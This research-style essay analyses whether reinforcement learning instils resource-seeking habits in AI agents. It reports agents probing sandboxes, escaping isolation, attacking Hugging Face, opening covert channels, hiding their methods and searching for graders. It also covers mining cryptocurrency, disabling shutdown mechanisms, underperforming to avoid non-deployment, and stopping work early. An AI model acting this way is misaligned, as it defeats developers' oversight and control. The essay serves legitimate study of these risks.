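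Knowledge of the scoring counts as a resource that agents pursue only if they also give up something to get it. There is some evidence that o3 did. OpenAI found that reasoning about scoring and oversight increased during the same training run, in tests of both ability and alignment, and that the model searched its environment for a grader more often. In one scenario, reasoning about being evaluated increased only when a high score would have blocked the model's deployment, so the model's interest depended on whether the knowledge was useful. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments, so this interest is unlikely to be a by-product of rewarded cheating.

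In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, versions of o3 received a direct instruction and a conflicting hint about what would earn reward. The late version followed the hint even when it had to decode it, by reasoning alone, from a notoriously unreadable programming language. OpenAI's agents also looked into how they were scored during an incident in July 2026. Yudelson and Ivanov's models made far less effort to find this out, perhaps partly because their training included a slight penalty for length. That penalty would discourage a long search for the scorer even where finding it would increase their reward.

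## Are time, tokens and context resources that an agent can gain?

Every training environment limits how long an attempt can run. Even a text-only mathematics problem has a maximum answer length. Limits are therefore more widely shared than files, tools or hidden facts. But an agent can do three things with its allowance. Suppose the harness allows ten turns for repairing the calendar library. The model can *spend* turns well, for example by using two on a test script. It can *save* turns for later by putting three shell commands on one line. Or it can *enlarge* the allowance by getting the harness to grant twenty turns. Spending and saving make the best of what the agent already has, and only enlarging adds to it, as taking the master key from its hook does.

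An agent usually has little opportunity to increase its turn, token or time limits during training. The harness or the training system keeps the turn counter, token cap and clock outside the sandbox, where the model's ordinary commands don't affect them. All the attempts in a group also have the same cap, so GRPO can't reinforce raising it, however useful extra turns would be. Attempts do differ in how they use and conserve these resources, and training can shape both.

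The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. The agent can't extend the window, but it can reuse the space by removing old text, whereas it can't reuse a turn.

### Longer reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes the first widely documented change in how models spend tokens during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO and rewarded only correct answers in the required format. The reward did not depend on length, but responses grew steadily longer as the model began to check its work and try alternative approaches. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

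R1-Zero's answers could at first run to 32,768 tokens. At step 8,200 of 10,400, the developers doubled this cap, and response length and performance both jumped. The extra tokens were clearly useful, but the model had done nothing to obtain them, so training could reinforce only the use of a larger budget. Arbital's passage about computing power also skips the step from a resource being useful to an agent being able to gain it.

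Some of the growth may not have been useful. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces part of it to GRPO dividing each response's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore discourages the tokens of the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

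To test this, the researchers trained a small model on competition mathematics with and without GRPO's divisions by length and by standard deviation. Responses grew longer in both runs while reward was rising. When the gains in reward slowed, ordinary GRPO kept lengthening responses, while the corrected version limited their length. The corrected version also produced much shorter wrong answers on benchmarks. So responses grow longer partly because longer reasoning helps and partly because of how the algorithm assigns credit.

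Later papers disagree about how much the bias matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on correct and incorrect responses led to longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. *R²PO* (2026) measured a small effect on 100 grade-school problems. As GRPO training continued, the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at 212. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the effects of correct and incorrect answers on length roughly balance in GRPO, and the bias is more serious in a related algorithm, GSPO, where it tends to shorten responses.

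A bias in the algorithm can make a model wordier in every environment, including the repository, the shop and the mathematics problem, even if longer attempts don't help in any of them. Someone who saw only the shared habit could mistake it for evidence of the averaging argument.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen reasoning either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shrank responses to almost nothing because the model could earn its reward with terse answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy often rises with length to a peak, then levels off or falls. Using more tokens, like gathering more information, helps only up to a point that depends on the task.

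### Training with a budget

Many developers now penalize long responses. In the simplest scheme, a correct answer earns 1 minus a small penalty per token, and a wrong answer earns 0. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding such a penalty naively often lowers performance. *LACONIC* (2026) set a budget of between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens for the average response, and training quickly brought the average below the budget and kept it close to that level.

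Another method, L1, puts the instruction "Think for n tokens" in the prompt. According to *CODA* (2026), the reward falls by 0.0003 for every token the answer is over or under the target, so a 1,000-token miss lowers it by 0.3. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for approaching an exact count can fill its budget with repetition. Such a reward gives the model a reason to use up tokens even when they don't improve the answer, but no reason to seek a larger budget.

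A cap on response length can shape behaviour even without a length penalty, because an answer cut off before its conclusion usually earns no reward. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses hit the cap at the start of training, and this share fell as the model adapted.

The resulting habit can outlast the cap. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained one copy of a model with a stated budget of 4,000 tokens and another with 16,000, then tested both with a cap of 64,000:

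| Model | Average tokens, no budget stated | Accuracy | Average tokens, training budget stated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 4,000 | 5,600 | 52.2% | 2,500 | 38.3% |
| Trained with 16,000 | 10,600 | 65.0% | 9,300 | 59.4% |

The original model averaged 23,400 tokens and answered 76.1% correctly. Both trained copies kept their outputs short even when they had plenty of room, which made them considerably less accurate. When the prompt stated their training budget, they stopped even earlier, well below that budget. The habit of using fewer tokens than available carried over from training with a limit to a setting without that limit, although the type of task stayed the same.

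A budget can also become a visible feature that different environments share. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives the agent its total budget at the start of an episode and the remaining budget after every turn. It does this for steps, tokens and calls to app interfaces in AppWorld, and for turns in BabyAI, a simple grid world. A countdown could look much the same in a code repository and a shop, so habits tied to it might carry over easily. Those habits may not be useful. In *BAGEN* (2026), which trained models to estimate how much budget a task would need, reinforcement learning without preparatory fine-tuning produced models that called every task impossible.

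### Stopping before the context runs out

*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, noticed in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept track of its own context window. As the model neared the limit, it began summarising its work and making quicker decisions. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though its estimates were very precise. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety".

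Cognition switched on a window of one million tokens but capped the model's use at 200,000, and the shortcuts disappeared. Because the model could not use the extra tokens, the improvement came from the larger limit it appeared to have. Sonnet 4.5 had been failing to spend tokens it already had, which is almost the reverse of acquiring more.

Training limits could produce such a habit. When an attempt ends at a limit, a rough but finished answer usually beats an unfinished one, whether the task is code, search or mathematics. *Budget Internalization* shows that the habit can remain after the limit is removed. But Anthropic aimed for the opposite with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, the model receives its total allowance at the start and an updated count after each tool call, and it was trained to use this information to keep working until the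 very end.

A developer could test whether training limits caused the early stopping by training copies of one model under different limits and comparing how early each stops when given the same context window. Measuring early stopping in successive checkpoints would also help. Cognition could do neither because it was testing a finished model from outside.

Other models also show this behaviour. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. The hardest version had 12 disks and needed 4,095 moves, which fitted within the models' limits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up and claimed that it lacked room in 73.4% of its failures. The figure was 66.3% for DeepSeek-R1, but only 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic doesn't list Sonnet 3.7 among the models that receive a running token count, so the behaviour doesn't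 seem to need one.

When a model expressed this worry during an attempt, it overestimated its token use by about 24%, while in other attempts models underestimated it by 19%. With the model and the number of disks held constant, attempts with this worry were also about 15 percentage points less accurate. This is a correlation, and a model may worry more when an attempt is going badly.

Igbinedion and colleagues then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on correct solutions that showed no such worry. When the examples had only even numbers of disks, the worry score on seven-disk puzzles fell from 0.63 to 0.34. Training on the puzzle solutions also raised accuracy on small path-finding problems from 3.3% to 30.0%. Training on all correct solutions, including worried ones, raised it to 23.3%, so most of the gain did not come from excluding the worried solutions.

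Early stopping seems to have weakened in later models. Anthropic found it so strong in Sonnet 4.5 that the harness for long coding projects had to clear the context window and start a new agent from a written handoff. Opus 4.5 largely lacked the behaviour, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes these resets as "dead weight" for that model. Neither account explains why the behaviour weakened.

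Changes in training could be responsible, but so could the information the models receive. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 get token counts automatically, while Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5 do not. Opus 4.5 appears in neither group, so comparing it fairly with Sonnet 4.5 would require giving both models the same count.

### Making the context last longer

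Harnesses can help a model do more with a fixed context window. Context editing deletes old tool results, and compaction replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. A memory folder lets the model write notes to files outside the window and read them later. Some harnesses also let the model start a subagent, which works on part of the task in its own fresh window.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that context editing improved results on an internal search test by 29%, or by 39% when combined with memory files. In another test, with 100-turn web searches, context editing cut token use by 84%.

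How much a model gains from these resources depends on what it keeps. In the BrowseComp tests that Anthropic describes, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. When Opus 4.6 could write code to select which tool results entered its context, its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. In a Pokémon game, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files after 14,000 steps, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges.

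Writing notes, filtering results and starting a subagent are the clearest cases here of an agent enlarging its context budget through its own actions. But the developers supplied the tools for this purpose, so the results show that models use such tools well, but not whether they look for more context when nobody has offered it.

Freeing context doesn't give a model more tokens to use. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that covers a model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. If the service summarises the conversation after a model has used 45,000 of 128,000 tokens, the model still has 83,000 left, because compaction during a task doesn't reset the budget. The developer, but not the model, can raise the total partway through. The budget is advisory, so the model may occasionally exceed it.

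A model could also gain tokens indirectly, by ending its turn with the work unfinished. A new message from the user starts a fresh budget, even if the message is just "Continue". Training would reinforce this only if something in the environment replied and the score depended on the finished work. In an environment that scores the first submission, a model that stops early fails.

### When an episode spans several windows

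If a repair takes three context windows, notes from the first can help the model in the third. Whether training reinforces writing such notes depends on how the developer assigns the score. If the final score determines the advantage of every action in all three windows, training can reinforce an early note listing failed fixes, just as it reinforced the test script. However, discounting like ROME's would leave such an early step with very little credit.

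Suppose the developer treats each window as a separate episode and scores each one by how many tests pass at its end. Writing the note uses a turn in the first window and helps only in the third, so training discourages it. The agent is then in the same position as one that leaves advice on a shared server for others.

Longer episodes could weaken the habit of stopping early too. If an episode continues from a summary after the context window fills, the model no longer has to finish before then. Training across several windows might therefore explain why early stopping faded in later models, but testing this would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without such episodes.

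### Which budgets can an agent enlarge?

| Budget | Shared across environments? | Can the agent enlarge it? | Has such a habit appeared in the cases above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | Yes, wherever the agent acts in steps | Not under a fixed cap | No |
| Tokens | Yes | Not under a hard cap. It can overrun an advisory budget or prompt a user to renew it | No. Longer reasoning is spending |
| Time | Common, though the limits vary widely | Not under a fixed time-out | No. Sonnet 4.5 ran commands in parallel, which saves time |
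| Context | Yes, but it matters mainly in long episodes | It can free space, or use a subagent's window if the harness allows | Yes, with tools supplied for the purpose. Whether reinforcement created the habit is unknown |

Turns, tokens and time come closest to being present in every environment, but because their limits are fixed, training has almost no chance to reinforce acquiring more of them. Training can instead teach ways of using an allowance that carry over between environments, such as reasoning at length or finishing early. However, an agent that first gained access to the harness's settings could raise its own limits.

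## Do permissions, tools and computing access help across environments?

The resources Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind were general-purpose things that an agent can gain, keep and convert into whatever it needs next. Permissions, tools and computing access fit that description better than information or time does. An agent with administrator rights on a computer can install a missing program, read a protected file or restart a crashed service, and it keeps those rights until the sandbox closes. These rights help with most jobs that involve a computer, unlike a clue about one fault.

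A *permission* is the right to read, change or run something the system would otherwise block. *Computing access* is the use of processors, memory and graphics cards. "Wider access" below means more permissions, tools or computing access than the developer provided for the task.

### What sandboxes have in common

Many code sandboxes run Linux, where an account called root can do almost anything, whether the sandbox holds a calendar library, a database or a folder of spreadsheets. The command for installing a package and the error message for a denied request also look much the same everywhere. The gradients for seeking access should therefore overlap strongly across these sandboxes.

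Flaws can recur in the same way. Git, which records a software project's history, is part of most code repositories. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, report that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released from MiMo-V2.6's training had leaks in their Git logs. They don't report how often a model exploited the leaks. But a model that had learned to read the history in one of these repositories could have tried the same in most of the others.

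Sandboxes can also connect to the same system. Before the incident described below, OpenAI ran both training and evaluation in containers from a single internal service. A container could offer a command line, Python, a browser and package installation, using an internal package server instead of the public internet. Some tasks also allowed access to web pages through a controlled cache, while others were meant to have no tools or internet access. Tasks therefore had much the same equipment available but different rules about what they could use.

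A shared server weakens the assumption that the environments are separate. If they are separate, the expected reward in environment i is Jᵢ(πᵢ), which depends only on how the agent behaves in that environment. If agents can write to a server that other sandboxes read, the expected reward becomes Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ), because what one agent does while repairing code can change what another finds while filling in a spreadsheet. GRPO still credits each attempt only with its own score.

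None of this applies in every environment. A simulated shop may give the model a browser but no command line, so getting wider access means logging in as the shop's manager. A mathematics problem without tools has no permissions to gain. The strategy "get more access when something blocks you" could apply to both the repository and the shop, but the model would have to carry it over without the familiar commands.

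Computing access helps in fewer environments than permissions do. The model normally runs outside the sandbox, so extra processors inside only speed up the programs the model runs and don't let it reason for longer. That could matter when a test suite takes half an hour and the attempt must end within two hours, but not for a calendar repair whose tests finish in seconds.

### When wider access raises the score

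Whether training reinforces gaining access depends on the state of the sandbox and on what the scorer checks. The calendar repair could take any of these forms:

| Situation | What wider access does | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox has everything the repair needs | Nothing | Slightly negative, because gaining it uses turns |
| The repair needs a package that the network rules block | Lets the model install the package | Positive |
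| The intended method can't work, and the scorer checks only the result | Lets the model reach the result another way | Decides between success and failure |
| The scorer fails any attempt that leaves the repository | Triggers the check | Negative |

Suppose that looking for wider access lowers a model's success rate from 70% to 65% when its tools work, and raises it from 0% to 30% when they are broken. If the model always looked before trying its tools, its average success rate would rise only if more than one sandbox in seven were broken. If it looks only after an error message, its success rate rises by 30 percentage points in broken sandboxes and stays the same in the others. Training can therefore favour looking for wider access after an error, however rare broken sandboxes are.

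GRPO gives successful workarounds in broken sandboxes more weight than their number suggests. If all eight attempts at a task fail, they have no effect. If one gets round the block and passes, its advantage is about +2.6, while each of the seven failures has an advantage of about −0.4. By comparison, a success in a group where half the attempts succeed has an advantage of only +1. Filtering for moderately difficult tasks doesn't reliably remove these cases. The filter drops a broken task while every attempt fails, but once one attempt in eight finds a way round the block, the task has the same success rate as a hard task that works properly.

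Scoring detected workarounds as failures isn't enough either. If a monitor catches nine in ten successful workarounds and sets their score to zero, looking for access still succeeds 3% of the time, while honest attempts never succeed, so looking still scores higher on average. To reverse this, the developer would have to score a detected workaround below an honest failure, or give credit for accurately reporting that the task can't be done. A credit of 0.1 would be enough, because looking for access would average only 0.03. OpenAI plans changes of both kinds, using reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour throughout reinforcement learning and training models to be more honest about their failures.

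### What OpenAI found in its training runs

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls that isolated them, communicated with one another and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then reviewed its models' reasoning and actions from training. The alignment section of its August 2026 report is the most direct public evidence on whether reinforcement learning has strengthened models' tendency to seek access.

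In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It could only send inputs to the original and compare the outputs. The agent found a weakness that gave it access to the program, copied the program and received a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings broadly, found that its browser ran with administrator rights and used them to change the time. It also received a positive reward.

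OpenAI calls this behaviour out-of-bounds infrastructure probing, and found that it became more frequent during part of one of the training runs for the model that contributed most to the July incident. It was especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or not working. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but at its scale of training it can't ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Large-scale training can therefore regularly include sandboxes in which a model can succeed only by gaining wider access.

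Access was useful in these sandboxes, though two examples can't show how common such cases were. The evidence that training reinforced probing is also fairly strong, because some attempts that involved probing earned reward and probing then became more common. However, the rise could also partly reflect changes in the mix of tasks or more frequent breakdowns later in the run. A stricter test would compare the scores of attempts at the same task with and without probing.

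The agents may still have learned something narrower than the averaging argument suggests. The agent with the social media post looked for administrator rights only after the interface had failed to offer what the task required. OpenAI's finding that probing was concentrated around missing tools fits a habit of seeking access when the available tools fall short better than a habit of acquiring access at the start of every task.

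OpenAI trains its models to divide work among subagents and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels when this tool was switched off. The rate of this unsanctioned communication stayed roughly level over one training run, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

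If training had reinforced all such communication equally, the overall rate should have risen too. Training may have strengthened the exchanges that helped an agent with its own task and weakened idle ones, leaving the total about the same. This is a guess, because OpenAI does not give scores for the two kinds.

OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training with the official tool, where working with other agents helps. That would be carry-over from environments with a collaboration tool to environments without one. Testing this would require training a second copy of the model without the tool and checking whether it improvised channels as often. OpenAI also found that training reinforced the behaviour once it had appeared, so its later growth may not have depended on the official tool.

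### An evaluation with unsolvable tasks

The July evaluation used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a given software weakness. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of them had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Per task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others (93/198 against 7/700).

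That is a very large difference for agents with the same kind of tools in the same kind of sandbox. If the agents had sought contact and access mainly because these help with tasks in general, far more agents with solvable tasks should have turned to the board. The agents that did so were mostly ones whose intended route had failed, which matches the pattern in training.

Participation also rose with reasoning effort, a setting that determines how much a model can think about a task. Models that OpenAI allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually join the board. A longer attempt offers more opportunities to do so, and an agent with an unsolvable task has more reason to use its whole allowance. The published figures don't separate the effects of task difficulty and attempt length.

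Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' motives. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answer keys. Many of the agents were already confident that their task was impossible, which would mean there was no genuine solution to steal. They wanted a general way to make the scorer pass an attempt that had not succeeded by the intended method.

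The agents thus sought access to get information about scoring, which is a good example of the convertibility Bostrom had in mind. But the information would not have raised their scores, because within hours of setting up the board they had already found a way to produce passing answers. They held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject those answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. All the access they gained afterwards seemed useful to them only because they were mistaken about the scorer.

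The July episodes therefore look at least as much like Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence as like the averaging argument. The agents reasoned explicitly about what would help them and acted on that reasoning, although it was wrong. A trained habit may have made them quicker to look beyond the sandbox, but it doesn't explain on its own why they singled out a place where they hoped to find details of the scorer. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, although rewarding each attempt for its own score gives them no reason to do that.

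The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness and a warning that any other approach would fail. They believed they were in a strict environment, in the sense used in the credential example. They still sought access, but this belief led them to put part of their effort into disguising how they had obtained their answers. A rule about methods discourages a habit during training only if the scorer can enforce it. Otherwise, training may favour attempts that hide the method well.

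This was an evaluation, so it can show what a model had learned earlier, but there is no evidence that the July attempts themselves changed any weights. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Those shares don't show which model was more inclined to join, because they also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI had launched.

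The evaluation has another weakness as a test of carry-over, because it used the same container service as training. OpenAI says that the research model had begun using the package server to reach the internet during training, so this route was not new to it, though the cybersecurity tasks may have been. A harder test would be to put the model in an environment with an unfamiliar operating system or only a browser, break one of its tools, and see whether it still looked for wider access.

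After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran in the production harness with the production system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) rather than the brief generic prompts used for research models.

The production prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, which may explain the whole drop. The production harness may also differ enough from the training environments that the habit carries over less. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Either way, how often a model seeks access depends strongly on its surroundings, and a model that does it often in one harness may rarely do it in another.

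Even a 100-fold fall in the rate at which agents compromise infrastructure can still leave a problem when agents share a server. Suppose, for illustration, that the change cut the rate from 20% to 0.2%. In a run of 10,000 agents, 20 would still compromise infrastructure. If one of them left a working route on the server, other agents would no longer need to discover it.

### ROME and the mined currency

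Cryptocurrency mining by Alibaba's ROME is the case closest to the popular picture of an AI system gathering resources, but it is also the weakest evidence for the averaging argument.

ROME's developers first learned of the behaviour from a burst of Alibaba Cloud firewall alerts about traffic from the training servers, not from their training curves. Some of the alerts concerned attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers initially suspected a faulty configuration or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred across several runs, and they found in the logs for the matching episodes that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. In the most striking case, it opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba machine to an outside address.

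No task prompt included instructions to do any of this. The developers describe the events as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase suggests instrumental convergence, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) made the connection explicitly. But in their account, the developers don't identify any goal that the mining served.

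The mining does not support the claim that these resources are useful, because the mined currency did not help with the assigned tasks. The attempts to reach the internal network might have been useful, since wider network access can help when a sandbox lacks a package or a file, but the developers don't connect the attempts with any such shortage.

There are also no scores to show whether training reinforced the mining. The developers report that the violations recurred intermittently, with no clear pattern over time. If training had been steadily reinforcing the mining, it should have become more frequent, so this is weak evidence against reinforcement. However, firewall alerts are a crude measure of how often a model does something.

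Some press accounts claimed more than this evidence supports. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the mining as a way to achieve a high score or reward, but also says it is unclear what triggered the mining. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* repeats the developers' description and adds no evidence about reward. Neither article reports that an episode with mining scored better than one without.

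The evidence on carry-over is no better, because the developers don't say which environments the episodes came from or whether the agent had first learned the behaviour somewhere else. The agent may not even have been seeking a resource. According to a follow-up statement attributed to Alibaba, quoted in the discussion of *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a model auditing a server's security had simulated a miner as an example of a suspicious process.

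The developers responded by building security temptations into ordinary training tasks. A code-editing task, for instance, might tempt the agent to change protected system files as a shortcut. They paired these tasks with model transcripts without the unsafe step, for both imitation and reinforcement learning. This training discourages seeking access, whatever caused the original events, because the agent practises finishing tasks with the permissions it already has.

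If the agent had used the diverted graphics processors for its task, for example to finish a slow computation before the attempt timed out, the final score could have rewarded the diversion and reinforced it as a habit.

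## How can a carried-over habit be told apart from other causes?

Suppose a model that learned to repair code is now booking a flat on a simulated website. It opens the staff page and requests a manager's login, which the booking doesn't require. Training in code repositories may have given it a habit of collecting access. It may instead have worked out during this episode that the login could help. It may be imitating its pretraining text, which includes many accounts of AI systems that gather power. Or it may have failed to make the booking and be trying anything it can. *Model Incrimination* (2026), a study of how to find the causes of worrying behaviour, warns that even simple confusion can produce a bad action, so the action alone does not establish misalignment.

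### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | The resource is plainly useless | The model can't write out its reasoning | Before and after reinforcement learning | Solvable and impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit reinforced elsewhere | Seeks it anyway | Seeks it anyway, unless the habit runs through written reasoning | Grows during training, and more if the resource paid off there | Both, or mainly after failures if it paid off there |
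| Reasoning within the episode | Leaves it | Seeks it less | Changes with reasoning ability | Wherever it seems likely to help |
| Imitation of pretraining text | Seeks it if the scene resembles the text | Seeks it anyway | Present beforehand | Little difference |
| General persistence | Leaves it while the task is going well | Seeks it after failures | Grows if training rewards trying again, with or without the resource | Mostly impossible tasks |

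Habit and reasoning are easiest to tell apart when the resource is useless. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which a simpler agent learned to open chests with keys. In environments with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a language model would do this, because any current one can explain why it would be a mistake, as GPT-4o did when asked. But a model can explain a mistake and still make it. In *Instrumental Choices*, a Gemini model acknowledged that a transfer of credits was outside the standard workflow and then made the transfer.

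Seeking a resource points to a carried-over habit rather than reasoning only if the model knows the resource is useless. The agents in OpenAI's July incident did not know this, so reasoning could still explain their search for access.

Suppressing written reasoning is a less informative test. Training may have reinforced the sentence "I should check what I have access to", in which case removing the reasoning also removes the habit. A network can also weigh an action without writing anything down. Persistence may be a habit that carried over from training too, though not a habit of seeking a resource.

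### Comparisons between differently trained models

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely than others to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown, hacking computer systems and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. A second model judges whether each response shows the behaviour. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they usually also differ in pretraining text, size and safety training.

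*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* reduces this problem by testing 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same scenarios. Most of the reported rise came before reinforcement learning began. The number of scenarios with instrumental behaviour rose from 19 after supervised fine-tuning to 29 after training on pairs of better and worse responses, then to 35 at step 200 of reinforcement learning. Only one version reached 35, and the count was 26 at step 175 and 29 at step 275, so the peak could easily be noise.

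The later fall is better supported. Between fine-tuning and the final version, the behaviour disappeared from 13 scenarios and appeared in 3 others. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model of the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

A habit learned in reinforcement learning can't explain behaviour that the model showed before that training, so these results fit imitation better. They are limited evidence about carry-over, though, because tasks with checkable answers in mathematics and code may have given the model few chances to gain resources. The measurements also have weaknesses, since the model only described what it would do, and two judge models agreed on only 55% of responses at step 200, compared with 88% at the end. Responses were cut off at 1,024 tokens, so if later versions reasoned for longer, more of their answers may have ended before they reached a plan.

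The best evidence for imitation comes from models that never went through reinforcement learning. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what they read about AI. The researchers then asked them to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would be useful for many goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of misaligned choices:

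| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the text. Both models then went through identical fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. Pretraining text can therefore change such choices a great deal without any reinforced habit. But a model that picks at random between two options would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may show indifference more than an inclination to seek power. Indifference can't explain the fall to 9%, because that is far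 below the random rate.

*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to consult textbooks while writing proofs. Before training, the model got 51.5% of proofs correct with a textbook and 55.7% without one. Training raised accuracy with a textbook to 79.5%. Accuracy also rose from 65.2% to 85.2% with books not used in training, and from 56.8% to 86.7% in new subjects. Something learned with one set of books clearly helped with others, and the untrained model's poor results make it unlikely that it already had the skill. But the new books were useful too, so a model that had learned to judge when to look something up would do just as well as one that looked things up by habit.

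### Changing the situation instead of the training

*Instrumental Choices* varied whether a shortcut was useful. In one version of each task, the rules permitted a shortcut that would help, and the ten models took it in 17 of 210 runs. In another, the shortcut was still permitted but no longer helped, and they took it in 1 of 210. This rules out a strong habit of taking whatever is available, at least for these models and shortcuts. Imitation doesn't explain the difference well either, because the scene was much the same in both versions. But the official way of completing the task was open in both, so a habit that starts only after a failure would not have shown up.

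When the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official route was open and in 37 of 210 if it was blocked. Of 83 shortcuts confirmed from transcripts, 74 came after an attempt at the official route. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. This pattern fits both persistence and reasoning, because the shortcut did get round the block. The benchmark has no version with a blocked route and a useless shortcut, which would distinguish the two explanations because a persistent model would try the shortcut anyway.

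Research on shutdown also points to persistence. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that several, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting when told that allowing shutdown took priority. For that model and setting, this rules out a self-preservation drive strong enough to override clear instructions, whether the drive came from training or from stories about AI.

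Behavior caused by unclear instructions can thus be mistaken for the result of any of the four explanations. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, studied a scenario in which a model learns that scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test will prevent its deployment. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below that threshold in 60.5% of attempts, which looked like self-preservation, but the prompt could also be read as a request to score low. When the researchers made the user's wishes clearer, R1's rate fell to 4.2%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to zero.

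However, reasoning about usefulness does not seem to explain everything. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) varied 12 features of 11 environments and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six features were strategic, such as whether an unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose, and six were not, such as instructions to act independently. The two kinds explained the models' behaviour about equally well. If reasoning about usefulness were the only cause, one would expect whether the action would work to be among the four features with the largest effects, but it was not.

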